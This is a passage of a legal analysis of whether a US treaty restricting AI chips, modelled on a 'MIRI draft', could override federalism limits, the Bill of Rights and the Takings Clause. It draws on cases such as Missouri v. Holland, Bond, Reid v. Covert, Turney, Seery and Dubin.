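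The law professor Nicholas Rosenkranz had developed this argument in a 2005 article, which Scalia cited. Rosenkranz (2014), in *Bond v. United States*, agrees with Scalia that *Holland* is wrong and the Court should overrule it. In a newspaper post on the day of the decision, Rosenkranz (2014) called the opinion "a masterpiece".

Scalia also worried that *Holland* left Congress "only one treaty away" from a general power to regulate. If *Holland* is right, he wrote, the President could sign a treaty with Latvia in which both countries promised to keep guns away from schools, and Congress could then revive the ban that the Court had struck down in *Lopez*.

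### The case for keeping *Holland*

The government had a good objection to Scalia's theory. Almost everyone accepts that a self-executing treaty can deal with some subjects that Congress could not regulate without a treaty, as the old treaties on foreigners' inheritances did. It would be strange if the President and the Senate could make such a rule by treaty, without the House, but not by a statute that the House had also passed.

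Scalia doubted that self-executing treaties had unlimited scope, but he thought that even if they did, it made sense to treat them differently from treaties that need a statute to take effect. The President and two-thirds of the senators must agree on every detail of a self-executing treaty. With a vague treaty followed by a statute, they must agree only that they want power over the subject, and ordinary majorities can then write the rules and change them at will. Scalia added that ordinary legislation could not alter the detailed treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the rule in *Whitney* that a later statute prevails. He may have meant that Congress could not pass the later statute either, if the subject lay outside its powers.

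Scalia's reading of the word "make" is also open to question. People usually make agreements in order to carry them out, and it would be strange to give a government the power to promise but not the power to perform. Scalia answered that the Court, in a case about private contracts, had distinguished making a contract from performing it. But that case interpreted a civil rights statute, so it is weak evidence of what the framers meant in 1787.

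The drafting history supports *Holland* less than its defenders once thought. Louis Henkin wrote that the framers had removed the words "enforce treaties" from the Necessary and Proper Clause because they were superfluous, but the words came from a draft of the clause on calling out the militia. Later practice is better evidence. Opinio Juris criticizes Scalia for leaving out constitutional history from the framing onward. Galbraith's research suggests that this omission matters, because both sides in congressional debates before 1920 assumed that Congress could carry out valid treaties.

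In his paper *Bond v. United States*, Sloss (2015) thinks the majority misunderstood the design of the Convention, but he still prefers its opinion to Scalia's. He argues that Scalia's theory contradicts the original understanding of the Constitution and would seriously harm the government's ability to conduct foreign affairs. Misreading a statute is a smaller problem, partly because Congress can rewrite it.

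Scalia's fear of unlimited power has some force if judges accept whatever Congress says a treaty requires. A court could address much of this concern without overruling *Holland* by deciding for itself what the treaty requires and whether the statute actually serves that end. It might then strike down a provision of a chip statute that regulated what students could learn about programming, while upholding the rest.

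### Thomas and Alito on what treaties may cover

Thomas asked what subjects a treaty may cover at all, a question that matters more for a treaty operating alone. He concluded that treaties may govern "intercourse" between nations but not purely domestic affairs. James Madison had described the object of treaties as external, and Alexander Hamilton had called them "agreements between sovereign and sovereign", rather than rules a government lays down for its own people. Thomas wrote that before the Constitution, American treaties that changed legal rights inside the country dealt only with foreigners or their property.

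This history would be useful to a chip owner because the convention in *Peggy* returned a French ship to French owners, whereas a chip treaty would govern what American companies do with their machines in the United States. Thomas also warned that a self-executing treaty on domestic matters would be especially dangerous because it would bypass the House.

The government would reply that, on the treaty's premise, the danger from machines in America extends beyond its borders. Thomas accepted that *Holland* fitted his theory because the birds crossed the border, and the early treatises he cited include promises not to fortify certain places. A country that makes such a promise limits what happens on its own soil because its neighbors feel threatened, and a mutual limit on AI hardware looks much the same.

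Alito's short opinion in Bond shows how a court might apply such a test. He thought a treaty must address "matters of legitimate international concern", and that controlling real chemical weapons easily met that standard. But if the Convention also required the United States to make Bond's conduct a federal crime, he thought it exceeded the treaty power to that extent. Under this approach, a court could uphold a chip treaty for large data centers and still consider a challenge from a university that used seventeen H100s to study proteins. The university would probably lose if the government could show that clusters of that size might train dangerous models. To support that argument, the government could cite the drafters' estimate that sixteen H100s could reach the banned scale in about two years.

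### *Holland* since 2020

*Bond* decided only that the Act did not cover Bond's conduct. The Court neither endorsed nor overruled *Holland*, so lower courts still have to follow it. Two have since done so, one much more willingly than the other. Both lower-court cases involved a federal law against Americans who sexually abuse children abroad. The government defended that law partly as implementing a treaty on the exploitation of children that the United States ratified in 2002.

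Micky Rife, a teacher from Kentucky who had lived in Cambodia for years, abused two of his pupils there. In *United States v. Micky Rife*, Kethledge (2022) held for the Sixth Circuit that the foreign commerce power did not support the conviction, because the abuse was unrelated to trade. The treaty was the only remaining basis, and Judge Kethledge upheld the conviction "based on Supreme Court precedent alone", remarking that *Holland* "might rest on shaky ground". He warned that a treaty on climate change or infectious disease might let Congress regulate almost anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022), his language invites the Supreme Court to reconsider the question.

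In *Rife*, the Sixth Circuit upheld a federal law on the basis of a treaty after finding that no other power supported it. Spiro could not find an example of this in 2013. But other appeals courts have upheld the same law under the foreign commerce power, so the treaty was necessary only on the Sixth Circuit's view.

The Third Circuit, whose judgment against Bond the Supreme Court had reversed, took a more favorable view of *Holland* in *United States of America v. Corrigan Clay* (Hardiman, 2025). Clay, who had abused his adopted daughter in Haiti, argued that Holmes's sentence about treaty statutes was only a passing remark. Judge Hardiman replied that it was the main, if not the only, reason the Supreme Court had upheld the bird law. He wrote that *Holland* "remains good law" and that anyone who concludes otherwise reads too much into *Bond*. He upheld the conviction under both the foreign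 commerce power and the treaty power.

The Supreme Court addressed the issue briefly in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), a case about the adoption of Native American children. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted for the majority that the treaty power does not literally authorize Congress to legislate, but she repeated, without examining it, the Court's earlier statement that treaties can let Congress deal with matters otherwise beyond its reach. Her opinion gives little sign of how the Court would rule if asked to overrule *Holland*. The 2014 votes in *Bond* do not help much either, because Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer have since left the Court.

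Even under Scalia's theory, Congress could use its commerce power to pass a law on AI chips. The government would probably not repeat its mistake in Bond of giving up the commerce power argument at trial.

A self-executing treaty could not fall back on the commerce power, because that power belongs to Congress and the President and the Senate cannot borrow it. If the Court adopted Thomas's limit and treated some chips as a purely domestic matter, the treaty could not bind their owners. Scalia's argument about Congress, taken alone, would restrict treaties that rely on statutes but not self-executing ones. A government that wanted to reach a noncommercial cluster would then have a new reason to write the owner's duties into the treaty itself. However, Scalia joined Thomas's opinion in full, so he evidently did not mean to allow that approach.

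## Reid v. Covert (1957): constitutional rights against treaties

*Holland* and *Bond* concerned whether the federal government had the power to act. An owner could concede that power and still object that being forced to surrender the chips would violate the Bill of Rights. The leading Supreme Court decision on that objection is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The government had cited agreements with Britain and Japan to defend military trials of two civilian women, and the Court ruled that both must go free. Four justices reasoned that no international agreement can release the government from constitutional limits, and later majorities have accepted that principle. The principle protects property less than it protected the two women, because the Constitution lets the government take property if it pays for it.

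### Two murder trials abroad

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at the airbase in England where they lived. Dorothy Smith killed her husband, an Army officer, at a post in Japan. Neither woman belonged to the armed forces, but an act of Congress, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, extended military law to everyone "accompanying the armed forces" abroad. Both women therefore faced courts-martial, in which military personnel decide the case without a civilian jury. Insanity was a central issue in both trials, and both ended in life sentences.

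A military appeals court overturned Covert's conviction because of errors about the insanity defense, and the Air Force planned to try her again in Washington. A civilian judge released her at her lawyer's request. Smith's father sought her release in West Virginia, where she was in a federal prison, and lost. On June 11, 1956, the Supreme Court ruled against both women, holding that the Constitution's jury guarantees did not apply when the government tried Americans abroad for crimes committed there. The Court then agreed to rehear the cases, and on June 10, 1957, it withdrew its earlier decisions and ruled for the women. Two of the five justices in the 1956 majority had retired by then, and a third, John Marshall Harlan, had changed his mind.

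The government based its defense partly on international agreements. In 1942, Britain had agreed that American military courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over crimes that American servicemen and their dependents committed there. In return, the United States promised that these courts would be willing and able to punish offenses against British law. An agreement with Japan had much the same effect. The government argued that the statute was necessary and proper for keeping these promises, essentially as Holmes had justified the bird law in *Holland*.

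### Black's three arguments

Justice Hugo Black thought it obvious that an agreement with a foreign country cannot give any branch of government a power that is "free from the restraints of the Constitution", and he gave three reasons.

One of Black's arguments was historical. Holmes had raised doubts about constitutional limits on treaties by stressing that the Supremacy Clause has a separate phrase for treaties, "under the Authority of the United States". Black replied that the framers chose this phrase to keep older agreements in force, such as the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War. He found nothing in the clause, or in the debates over drafting and ratifying the Constitution, to suggest that treaties were exempt from the Constitution's prohibitions.

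Black also argued that a treaty free of those prohibitions would amount to a constitutional amendment by the wrong procedure. Article V requires the approval of three-quarters of the states, whereas a treaty needs only the President and two-thirds of the senators present. He wrote that the Constitution's prohibitions bind every branch and cannot be nullified even "by the Executive and the Senate combined". If the country could no longer meet its foreign commitments within the Constitution, he argued, it could amend it. He thought this need not take long, since the states had ratified amendments in less than two years on average and had taken ten months to ratify the one repealing Prohibition. Ten months would still exceed the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline.

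Finally, Black pointed to the rule from *Whitney* that a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. He called it "completely anomalous" to exempt treaties from the Constitution when they can be overridden by a statute, which must itself comply with the Constitution. For example, if a treaty could validly abolish jury trials, Congress could restore them with an ordinary law.

The Article V argument about amendments seems to be the most important, because it gives a reason why treaties must respect individual rights. The history explains why the framers used two different phrases, but does not by itself prove that treaties must respect those rights.

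Black said that none of this was new, and quoted *Geofroy v. Riggs*, an 1890 Supreme Court decision. T. Lawrason Riggs had died in Washington without a will, and the common law barred two of his nephews from inheriting his land because they were French citizens. The Court held that an 1853 convention with France let them inherit. Justice Stephen Field wrote that the treaty power has no limits except those the Constitution places on the government and those arising from the nature of the federal and state governments, but that it does not extend so far as "to authorize what the Constitution forbids". He added that a treaty could not change the character of the government, or give away part of a state without that state's consent.

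Both sides in a chip case could quote Field. An owner would stress his words about what the Constitution forbids, while the government would cite his next sentence, where he found no other limit on what treaties can settle if the matter is properly a subject of negotiation. The passage was not needed to decide the case, since the nephews won and nobody had claimed that the convention violated a constitutional right.

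Black also addressed *Holland*, which many people had read as allowing the government to evade the Constitution by treaty. He answered that the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific constitutional provision, and that the Tenth Amendment, on which Missouri had relied, does not bar a valid treaty. On this reading, a treaty can expand Congress's regulatory power without reducing individuals' rights against the government. A university might therefore lose its argument that only the state can regulate its seventeen H100s but still win its claim to compensation.

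### How much authority the opinion carries

Black wrote for only four of the eight justices who took part in *Reid*, though lawyers often cite his reasoning as if the whole Court had adopted it. Chief Justice Earl Warren and Justices William O. Douglas and William Brennan joined him. Felix Frankfurter and Harlan supplied the fifth and sixth votes but agreed only that the military could not try civilian dependents in peacetime for crimes punishable by death. Tom Clark and Harold Burton dissented.

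Neither Frankfurter nor Harlan adopted Black's discussion of treaties. Their opinions differed from his mainly on how far the Constitution applies to Americans abroad (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States Reports, Volume 354*, 1957). The difficult precedent was *In re Ross* (1891), in which the Court upheld the murder conviction of a sailor whom the American consul in Yokohama had tried without a jury under a treaty with Japan. The Court declared that the Constitution "can have no operation in another country". Black dismissed *Ross* as a relic. Frankfurter explained it by the long history of consular courts, which Western governments had justified by their distrust of local justice. Harlan thought it still showed that a jury might be unnecessary where foreign conditions made one "impractical and anomalous".

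This disagreement would hardly matter for a data center in Virginia, because nobody doubts that the Bill of Rights applies there. Harlan also wrote that a military trial, however practical, could not stand if the Constitution guaranteed the women a jury, and he evidently did not think the agreement with Britain made any difference.

*Reid* involved executive agreements, so it did not strictly decide what a treaty can do. Black acknowledged this in a footnote, observing that an executive agreement cannot rank higher than a treaty. If the Constitution limits treaties, it must therefore limit executive agreements too. The reverse does not follow, so the opinion's weight for treaties depends on how persuasive Black's reasoning is.

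According to the annotated Constitution on Justia, the Supreme Court had apparently never struck down a treaty, although it had said since the 1850s that it could. A federal appeals court came close in 1957, in *Power Authority of New York v. FPC*. It held that a reservation the Senate had attached to a 1950 treaty with Canada was not properly part of the treaty. It added that if the reservation had been part of the treaty, it would have been an invalid attempt to amend federal statutes without following the constitutional procedure. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment as moot. The appeals court's reasoning could still create problems for a chip treaty if the Senate added a clause about American owners that the other countries had not negotiated.

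### The embassy signs in *Boos v. Barry*

Later majorities settled most of the questions that *Reid* had left open. In *Kinsella v. Singleton* (1960), the Court extended the ban on peacetime courts-martial of civilian dependents to crimes that do not carry the death penalty. Clark, who had dissented in *Reid*, wrote the opinion. A majority adopted *Reid*'s broader principle about international agreements in *Boos v. Barry* (1988).

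A 1938 law banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy in Washington if they tended to bring that country's government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Three people wanted to carry signs such as "RELEASE SAKHAROV" outside the Soviet embassy and "STOP THE KILLING" near the Nicaraguan one. They argued that the law violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The law's defenders replied that the United States had international obligations to protect the dignity of diplomats. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a treaty the Senate had approved, requires a host country to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent any impairment of an embassy's dignity.

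Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices on this point, quoted Black's sentence about the restraints of the Constitution and called it "well established". She reasoned that an interest recognized by international law does not automatically justify restricting speech. The Court struck down the ban on signs. It upheld the part of the law that let police disperse crowds near embassies, because a lower court had limited that power to crowds that threatened an embassy's security or peace.

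*Boos* strengthened *Reid* by applying its principle where the international obligation came from a treaty. But the Court did not have to choose between the Constitution and the treaty. Congress had carried out the same convention outside Washington with a less restrictive statute against threatening or harassing foreign officials, so O'Connor concluded that the ban on signs was broader than necessary. She left open whether international law might ever require adjusting First Amendment rules for the sake of foreign officials.

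Roberts assumed the principle in *Medellín* when he discussed making international judgments binding in American courts. A court today would almost certainly reject an argument that a chip treaty overrides the Bill of Rights.

### A forbidden act and an act that must be paid for

Because the jury guarantee forbade Clarice Covert's court-martial, no payment to her could have made it lawful, and the only remedy was to release her. The Takings Clause, by contrast, does not prohibit takings but "places a condition on the exercise of that power", namely payment, as the Supreme Court explained in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987).

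Black clearly regarded the just compensation requirement as a restraint on the government abroad. His examples of constitutional limits that already applied outside the country included two just compensation cases, one of them over radar equipment in the Philippines.

A clause in a chip treaty requiring owners to surrender their hardware would therefore not be void simply because it took property. If the clause were self-executing, a court could order an owner to deliver the chips, and the United States would owe the owner their value. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but the owner's right to it would exist from the day of the taking.

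The Takings Clause may not help owners keep their chips, because property owners have usually been unable to use it to block a taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker tried to stop a federal agency from using and disclosing its trade secrets. The Supreme Court held that a company cannot get a court order blocking a legally authorized taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterward.

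An owner could contest each of those conditions, but the strongest argument would probably be that no valid law authorized the taking. The steel companies in *Youngstown* got their mills back because Truman had acted without authority, not because he had failed to pay. An owner would therefore do better to argue that the treaty was not self-executing than to object to the loss of property. An argument about public use would be weak, since courts define the term broadly and preventing a dangerous technology would surely qualify.

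Whether the owner could sue later is less certain. If the treaty or a federal statute closed every court to the owner's claim, courts would no longer have that reason for refusing to stop the taking, and a judge might block the surrender until the government provided a way to pay the owner. Government lawyers who wanted the chips quickly would therefore have some reason to keep a court open to the owner's claim.

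Negotiators might also state in the clause that owners will receive nothing, but under *Reid* that sentence could not cancel the government's duty to compensate them. A judge could disregard the sentence and enforce the rest of the clause, or refuse to enforce the clause if the President and the Senate had plainly meant to take the chips only for free. The first outcome seems more likely, because courts generally prefer to save as much of a law as possible.

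Other parts of the same treaty could violate absolute constitutional prohibitions. Article IX of the MIRI draft has governments ban certain AI research. If a ban on publishing research violated the First Amendment, the government could not cure the violation by compensating the researcher, whereas it could take a company's servers if it paid for them. A court would have to refuse to enforce the publication ban, as the Supreme Court did with the ban on signs in *Boos*.

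### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law". This normally requires the government, at a minimum, to tell people what it intends to take and give them a fair chance to object. Unlike the Takings Clause, this requirement can stop the government from acting, though often only until it holds a hearing.

A hearing would not let an owner reargue whether the United States should have joined the treaty. In *Bragg v. Weaver* (1919), Virginia officials had taken earth from private land to repair a road. The Supreme Court held that the landowner had no right to a hearing on whether the road needed the earth, but did have a right to one on compensation, which could be held after the taking.

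An owner would have a stronger claim to an early hearing on facts about the particular cluster, such as whether it exceeds the MIRI draft's threshold. Officials might count a neighbor's servers, misjudge the speed of a connection between two buildings, or miscalculate how many H100s a set of older chips is equivalent to. The draft gives the international inspectorate fourteen days' notice of a move, but its article on consolidation contains no procedure for owners, so officials would have to add one.

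Whether a hearing must come before a seizure depends partly on whether the property could disappear. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because its holder could have sailed it away, hidden it or destroyed it. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it held that the government must generally give notice and a hearing before seizing a house in a drug case, because a house cannot be moved. A small cluster resembles the yacht, since seventeen processors fit in the back of a truck. A large data center is closer to the house, though its owner could still remove the chips. Officials might forbid removal first and decide about surrender after a hearing.

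The treaty would risk a constitutional challenge if it made an international body the final judge of these disputes. A 1907 convention proposed an international court to hear appeals from national courts in prize cases like the *Peggy*'s. According to the commentary on Justia, President William Howard Taft objected that no treaty could give part of the judicial power of the United States to a tribunal unknown to the Constitution, and the governments compromised. A chip owner could raise the same objection if the Executive Council made the final decision on whether an American cluster was covered.

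### Foreign owners

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), foreign companies that own chips in the United States have a good claim to the same constitutional protection as American owners.

In January 1917, a Russian shipping corporation acquired contracts for two ships that a New York company was building. That August, after the United States entered the First World War, the government requisitioned the contracts and the unfinished ships under a statute that promised just compensation, and later set the compensation at about $1.4 million. The Russian corporation, whose lawyers said it had received no payment, sued for just compensation, valuing the contracts at $4 million. By then the Bolsheviks had overthrown the Russian government that the United States recognized. The Court of Claims dismissed the case under an older statute that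 let foreigners sue there only if their own government gave Americans the same right. The court reasoned that an unrecognized government could not meet this condition.

The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the company was an "alien friend", meaning a foreigner whose country was not at war with the United States, and that the Fifth Amendment therefore protected it. By taking the property, the United States "became bound to pay just compensation". This obligation held even if the Soviet government confiscated American property in Russia, because the Constitution's standard for the United States does not depend on how other governments behave.

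A Chinese company with servers in California could rely on this reasoning even if China offered American owners nothing for their servers. The two governments could not make the American obligation depend on Chinese payments just by writing that condition into the treaty.

*Russian Volunteer Fleet* gives foreign owners less protection on access to court. Hughes read the wartime statute as letting foreigners sue without meeting the reciprocity condition, partly because a different reading would have raised serious constitutional doubts, but he did not hold that Congress could never impose such a condition. A similar rule still applies in the Court of Federal Claims, so the Chinese company might have to show that Americans can sue the Chinese government in China's courts, or argue that the rule cannot defeat a constitutional claim. Hughes also stressed that the claim did not come from a foreign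 government, so it is less clear whether the decision covers a cluster that a foreign state owns directly.

A foreign company could avoid the reciprocity problem by holding its chips through an American subsidiary, which would sue as an American corporation. The law has sometimes respected that separation even in wartime. In a case about property the government had taken during the First World War, the U.S. Supreme Court (1928) held that an American corporation's property was not enemy property under the relevant statute, even if an enemy owned all its stock. The Court was interpreting one statute, and Congress later gave the government broader powers over foreign-owned property. In *Silesian-American Corp. v. Clark* (1947), the Court upheld a wartime seizure of shares in an American company under those powers, but repeated that the Constitution guarantees friendly foreigners just compensation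 when the United States requisitions their property.

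## Radar sets in the Philippines and a villa in Austria: when owners had to be paid

After *Reid*, a chip treaty could not cancel an owner's right to compensation. The owner would have to prove that the United States had taken the chips and prove their value. The closest precedent is *Turney v. United States* (1953). The Army had recovered secret radar from people who had lawfully bought it, and the Court of Claims made the government pay. Two years later, in *Seery v. United States*, the same court held that an agreement with Austria did not excuse the United States from paying for its use of a villa. That court no longer exists, but its decisions still bind the Court of Federal Claims, where a chip owner would sue. If the government considered AI chips too dangerous to pay for, it would rely on *Dubin v. United States* and *United States v. Caltex*, in which owners recovered little or nothing.

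### Secret radar in a surplus depot

In September 1946, two American veterans, Paul Ranslow and Vernon Childers, bought the supplies at a US air depot on the Philippine island of Leyte for $400,001. A father and son in Hong Kong, the Khoongs, provided most of the money. The United States had paid about $5.5 million for the supplies and was selling them on behalf of the newly independent Philippine government. The buyers transferred everything to a company, whose employees found classified military radar among the supplies that December. An Air Force command had forbidden the sale of any radar, but someone had apparently left this equipment there by mistake. Neither side knew about it at the time of the sale.

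Childers tried to sell the radar to the Chinese Nationalist air force. He first asked the American military attaché's staff in China for clearance, because he did not want to be blamed if the Communists got hold of it. The staff alerted the military. The company refused to let the Air Force remove the key components without payment, and it turned down an offer to trade the radar for an equal weight of commercial communications equipment. In July 1947, an American general left word that the United States wanted to negotiate the radar's return but would otherwise have the Philippine government help seize it. Ranslow answered that the company would resist a seizure but would sell at a reasonable price. The general replied that the War Department did not want to buy back something it had sold by accident.

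On July 30, at the suggestion of American representatives, the Philippine president's office banned the export of everything at the depot. To free its other goods, the company promised in writing to keep the radar separate and not to sell it. An Army captain took charge of the radar on October 13. In November the company signed an agreement returning it in exchange for a receipt, and said it intended to claim for its losses. The Army shipped away 312 boxes.

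Judge Madden held that the United States had taken the radar, even though, on paper, the company had consented and a foreign government had imposed the embargo. He thought the Philippines had naturally complied with a request from the country that had just liberated it, and that the embargo had put "irresistible pressure" on the company to come to terms. He also rejected the argument that officials had lacked permission to sell the radar and the company had therefore never owned it, because the law on surplus sales protected buyers who had paid in good faith. Finally, the government argued that the Takings Clause did not apply abroad. Madden found no decision directly on point but saw no practical difficulty in applying the clause there. Justice Black later cited the case in *Reid*.

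*Turney* would help a chip owner who gave in without receiving a formal order. Suppose officials warned a company that it would lose its export licenses unless it moved its processors into a monitored facility, and the company signed an agreement to move them. It could later argue that it had not consented freely, especially if it had reserved its claim in the agreement, as the Leyte company did. It could argue the same if an allied government had applied the pressure at American request. But an embargo is not necessarily a taking. Madden dated the taking from the day the Army took possession, more than two months after the exports stopped. No treaty required the United States to recover the radar, so the case concerns only payment and does not show that a treaty can compel surrender.

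### What the radar was worth

The estimates of the radar's value differed enormously:

| Who proposed it | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 65 percent of the $441,890 that the equipment had originally cost | $287,228 |
| The court's commissioner, who heard the evidence | The military's suggested price for noncombat surplus, by weight | $36,825 |
| The government | Ten cents a pound, the rate for demilitarized combat equipment | $7,366 |
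| The court | No stated formula | $75,000, plus 4 percent annual interest |

Madden thought the company's figure was far too high. The region already had too much communications equipment, and nobody could export the radar after the embargo, which the government itself had caused. Compensation normally depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. But here the government had destroyed the company's market and then seized equipment it would otherwise have had to buy at market prices, so Madden awarded the company part of the government's gain.

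Chief Judge Jones, joined by Judge Whitaker, dissented in part in *Turney v. United States* and would have limited the award to $36,825. He reasoned that both sides had been mistaken about what the depot contained and that the officials in charge had no authority to declare radar surplus. He would therefore have paid for the radar as if it were ordinary equipment of the same weight. The judges split three to two on the amount, but all five agreed that the government owed something.

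The dispute over value would probably recur with chips. A treaty that banned large training runs would lower the price of AI hardware before the government collected it, and the government would then offer the lower price. An owner could cite *Turney* to argue that the government should not profit from a market it had ruined. But Madden called the situation "unique" and suggested a lower award where the government only wants to keep equipment out of the wrong hands and gains nothing financially. In that case, he wrote, it might be fair to pay strictly for the owner's loss. Destroying chips fits that description rather well, but a company whose processors kept working in a government facility would have a better claim to more than its loss.

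The Khoongs also claimed the money. Shortly after the Army took possession, they had contracted to buy "the entire property" at the depot, and they said this included the radar. The court found that neither side had meant to include the radar, partly because the company had promised two governments not to sell it. Anyone selling a data center while a chip treaty is taking effect would be wise to state in the contract who will receive the compensation.

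### An opera singer's villa

Maria Jeritza was an Austrian soprano and a star of the Metropolitan Opera in New York. She moved to the United States in 1935 and became a citizen in 1944, but still owned a lakeside villa in Austria with about two dozen rooms. In the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered, the US Army took over the villa and used it for two years as a rest center for officers. When Jeritza returned in 1948, she found the house badly damaged and almost all of her furniture, silver and paintings gone. She sued under her married name, Seery.

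The government again argued that the Takings Clause did not apply abroad, and the court again disagreed. The government also called the villa enemy property, but Madden answered that the United States had repeatedly described Austria as a liberated country. He added that an officers' club in a resort area, some months after the fighting, was hardly a military emergency.

The government's remaining defense was a June 1947 agreement between the American high commissioner in Austria and the Austrian chancellor. The United States had agreed to pay about 308 million schillings, then worth roughly $15 million, to settle all obligations that American forces had incurred in Austria. Austria would handle the individual claims, including those of foreigners who owned property there. The government argued that this agreement counted as a treaty under the Supremacy Clause, so Seery had to seek her money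 from Austria.

In *Seery v. United States*, Madden (1955) replied that an executive agreement, which the Constitution does not mention, "cannot impair Constitutional rights". He also pointed out that Congress had consented to lawsuits over takings, and thought it would be incongruous for the executive branch alone to undo that consent. The other four judges agreed.

The same kind of settlement might appeal to the members of a chip treaty. For instance, the United States could pay China a lump sum for all the Chinese-owned processors it had collected in America and leave the companies to seek compensation from Beijing. Under *Seery*, an executive agreement of this kind would not end a company's claim against the United States.

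Seery won on the law but recovered little money. Madden decided *Seery v. United States* again in 1958, after a trial, and awarded her $11,000, including interest. The Army had occupied the house for only two of the thirteen years she was away, and German authorities had used it as a hospital before that. The American captain who prepared the villa for guests had sent out for dishes, which suggested that the cupboards were not full of her china. Madden believed that some of her possessions had disappeared while the Army was there, but he admitted that he chose the sum "without any pretense of accuracy". He thought the Army should have made an inventory when it moved in, but he would not make it pay for things it had probably never had. Chip owners should find it easier to prove what they lost, because the MIRI draft's register would already list their hardware.

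### Formal treaties after *Reid*

Madden limited his holding to executive agreements and expressly left aside "the true doctrine as to formally ratified treaties which conflict with the Constitution". Oliver (1955), in *Executive Agreements and Emanations from the Fifth Amendment*, imagined that the Senate approved a treaty with Austria on the same terms as the 1947 agreement and that another owner then sued. He thought that owner would lose on the court's reasoning. He predicted that supporters of Senator Bricker's campaign against the treaty power would notice the hint that formal treaties could take property without compensation.

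*Reid* closed part of this gap in 1957, since Black's reasoning, which the Supreme Court later adopted in *Boos*, also covers formal treaties. But *Reid* did not decide whether a treaty can stop an owner from suing for compensation, because Clarice Covert and Dorothy Smith were asking for release, not payment. In *Seery*, Madden had mentioned *Hannevig v. United States*, an earlier case in which his court treated a Senate-approved treaty with Norway as withdrawing the government's consent to a lawsuit, so an owner could still have a right to compensation but be unable to sue for it.

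Oliver also wanted to confine *Seery* to property that the United States itself had taken. He distinguished such takings from settlements in which another country nationalizes Americans' property and the US government accepts a lump sum for all their claims, often much less than the owners lost. An American company with a data center abroad might face such a settlement if the host country seized its chips under the treaty. The company would have a much better claim if it could show that the United States had requested the seizure, as in *Turney*.

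### Missile parts at a surplus sale

Morris Dubin, a former grocer, bought a lot described as radar domes and cable for $3,162.62 at an Air Force surplus sale in Ohio in July 1950. It included 219 radar units from the guidance systems of two Navy missiles, one of which was still in service. According to the findings of fact printed with Davis's concurrence in *Dubin v. United States*, nothing on the boxes or the devices indicated that they were secret. The Air Force had told the Navy about the sale in advance, and the Navy had replied that it did not need the equipment.

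Dubin's brother mailed about 11,000 copies of a sales bulletin, and one reached Navy officials. They demanded the radar, along with power units that Dubin had bought from other dealers, and warned that keeping it might violate the Espionage Act. The Korean War had just begun, and Dubin handed everything over. The Navy's receipts reserved his full right to compensation, and he claimed $85,612.50, which he said was the market value.

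Madden (1961), in *Morris Dubin v. United States*, ruled that Dubin could not recover the market value of his radar devices if they related to the national defense. Under the Espionage Act, even someone who had acquired such a device lawfully committed a crime by keeping it after an authorized official demanded it. Dubin's title was therefore "completely vulnerable". Madden compared the radar to narcotics, liquor and firearms, which he wrote the government can seize without paying when a statute bans their possession, unless a statute provides for compensation. But officials had sold Dubin the radar by mistake, so in fairness he should get his money back. Madden distinguished his own opinion in *Turney* by saying that no comparable statute had applied to the Leyte radar.

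After a trial, Whitaker (1966), in *Morris Dubin v. the United States*, found that the equipment did relate to the national defense. He awarded Dubin $4,951.48, which covered the lot, the power units and some freight. The government had already agreed to pay this amount.

Officials might try the same approach with chips. The United States already restricts exports of advanced processors for national security reasons, so the government could call an H100 an appliance "relating to the national defense" and demand that its owner hand it over. If the argument succeeded, owners could do even worse than Dubin. He received a refund because the government had made a mistake in selling him the radar, and a company that had bought its processors from Nvidia could not make that claim.

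The company would answer that its title had no defect. *AST/Servo Systems, Inc. v. United States* (Davis, 1971) concerned a dealer that had bought 34 guidance sets from Atlas nuclear missiles for $75 or $300 each and advertised them at $3,895. The Air Force had sold them as surplus without removing sensitive parts, then demanded them back under the Espionage Act. Both sides accepted that the Act applied, although the sets were not classified. Judge Davis limited the dealer's recovery to its costs because the Air Force's original sale had been invalid. He added that if the government seizes unclassified goods unconnected with the national defense, it should pay their value. In *Dubin* he had already expressed "the gravest doubt" that the Act could cover surplus equipment the military had sold without keeping it secret. It would be even odder to apply the Act to a commercial chip that the government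 had never owned and that customers can rent by the hour.

*Dubin* also depended on a criminal statute that was in force before Dubin bought the radar. On the usual view, a treaty cannot create a crime, so a government acting under a treaty alone would have to show that the existing Espionage Act covers chips. Bypassing Congress might therefore make it harder for the government to avoid paying owners.

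### Oil terminals in the path of an army

The government could base an argument from emergency on *United States v. Caltex, Inc.* (1952). Several oil companies owned terminals in Manila when Japan invaded the Philippines in December 1941. On Christmas Day, the US Army told them by letter that it was requisitioning the terminals. Six days later, while Japanese troops were entering the city, Army engineers blew up the terminals so that the enemy could not use them. After the war, the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed but not for the terminals.

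The Court of Claims ruled for the companies, but the Supreme Court reversed, by seven votes to two according to Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. Chief Justice Vinson relied on an old rule that public authorities need not pay the few people whose property they destroy to save a whole community from imminent danger. A footnote cites the Lord Mayor of London in 1666, who would not order forty wooden houses demolished for fear of being held liable, after which half the city burned. Vinson stressed that the Army had destroyed the terminals, "not appropriated" them for later use. He also noted that the companies would have had no claim if the Army had retreated first and destroyed the terminals afterward.

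Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black, who wrote *Reid* five years later. Douglas accepted that the Army was entitled to choose this property for destruction. But he thought the public should bear the cost, because the Army had destroyed the property to help win the war, just as it might have requisitioned food.

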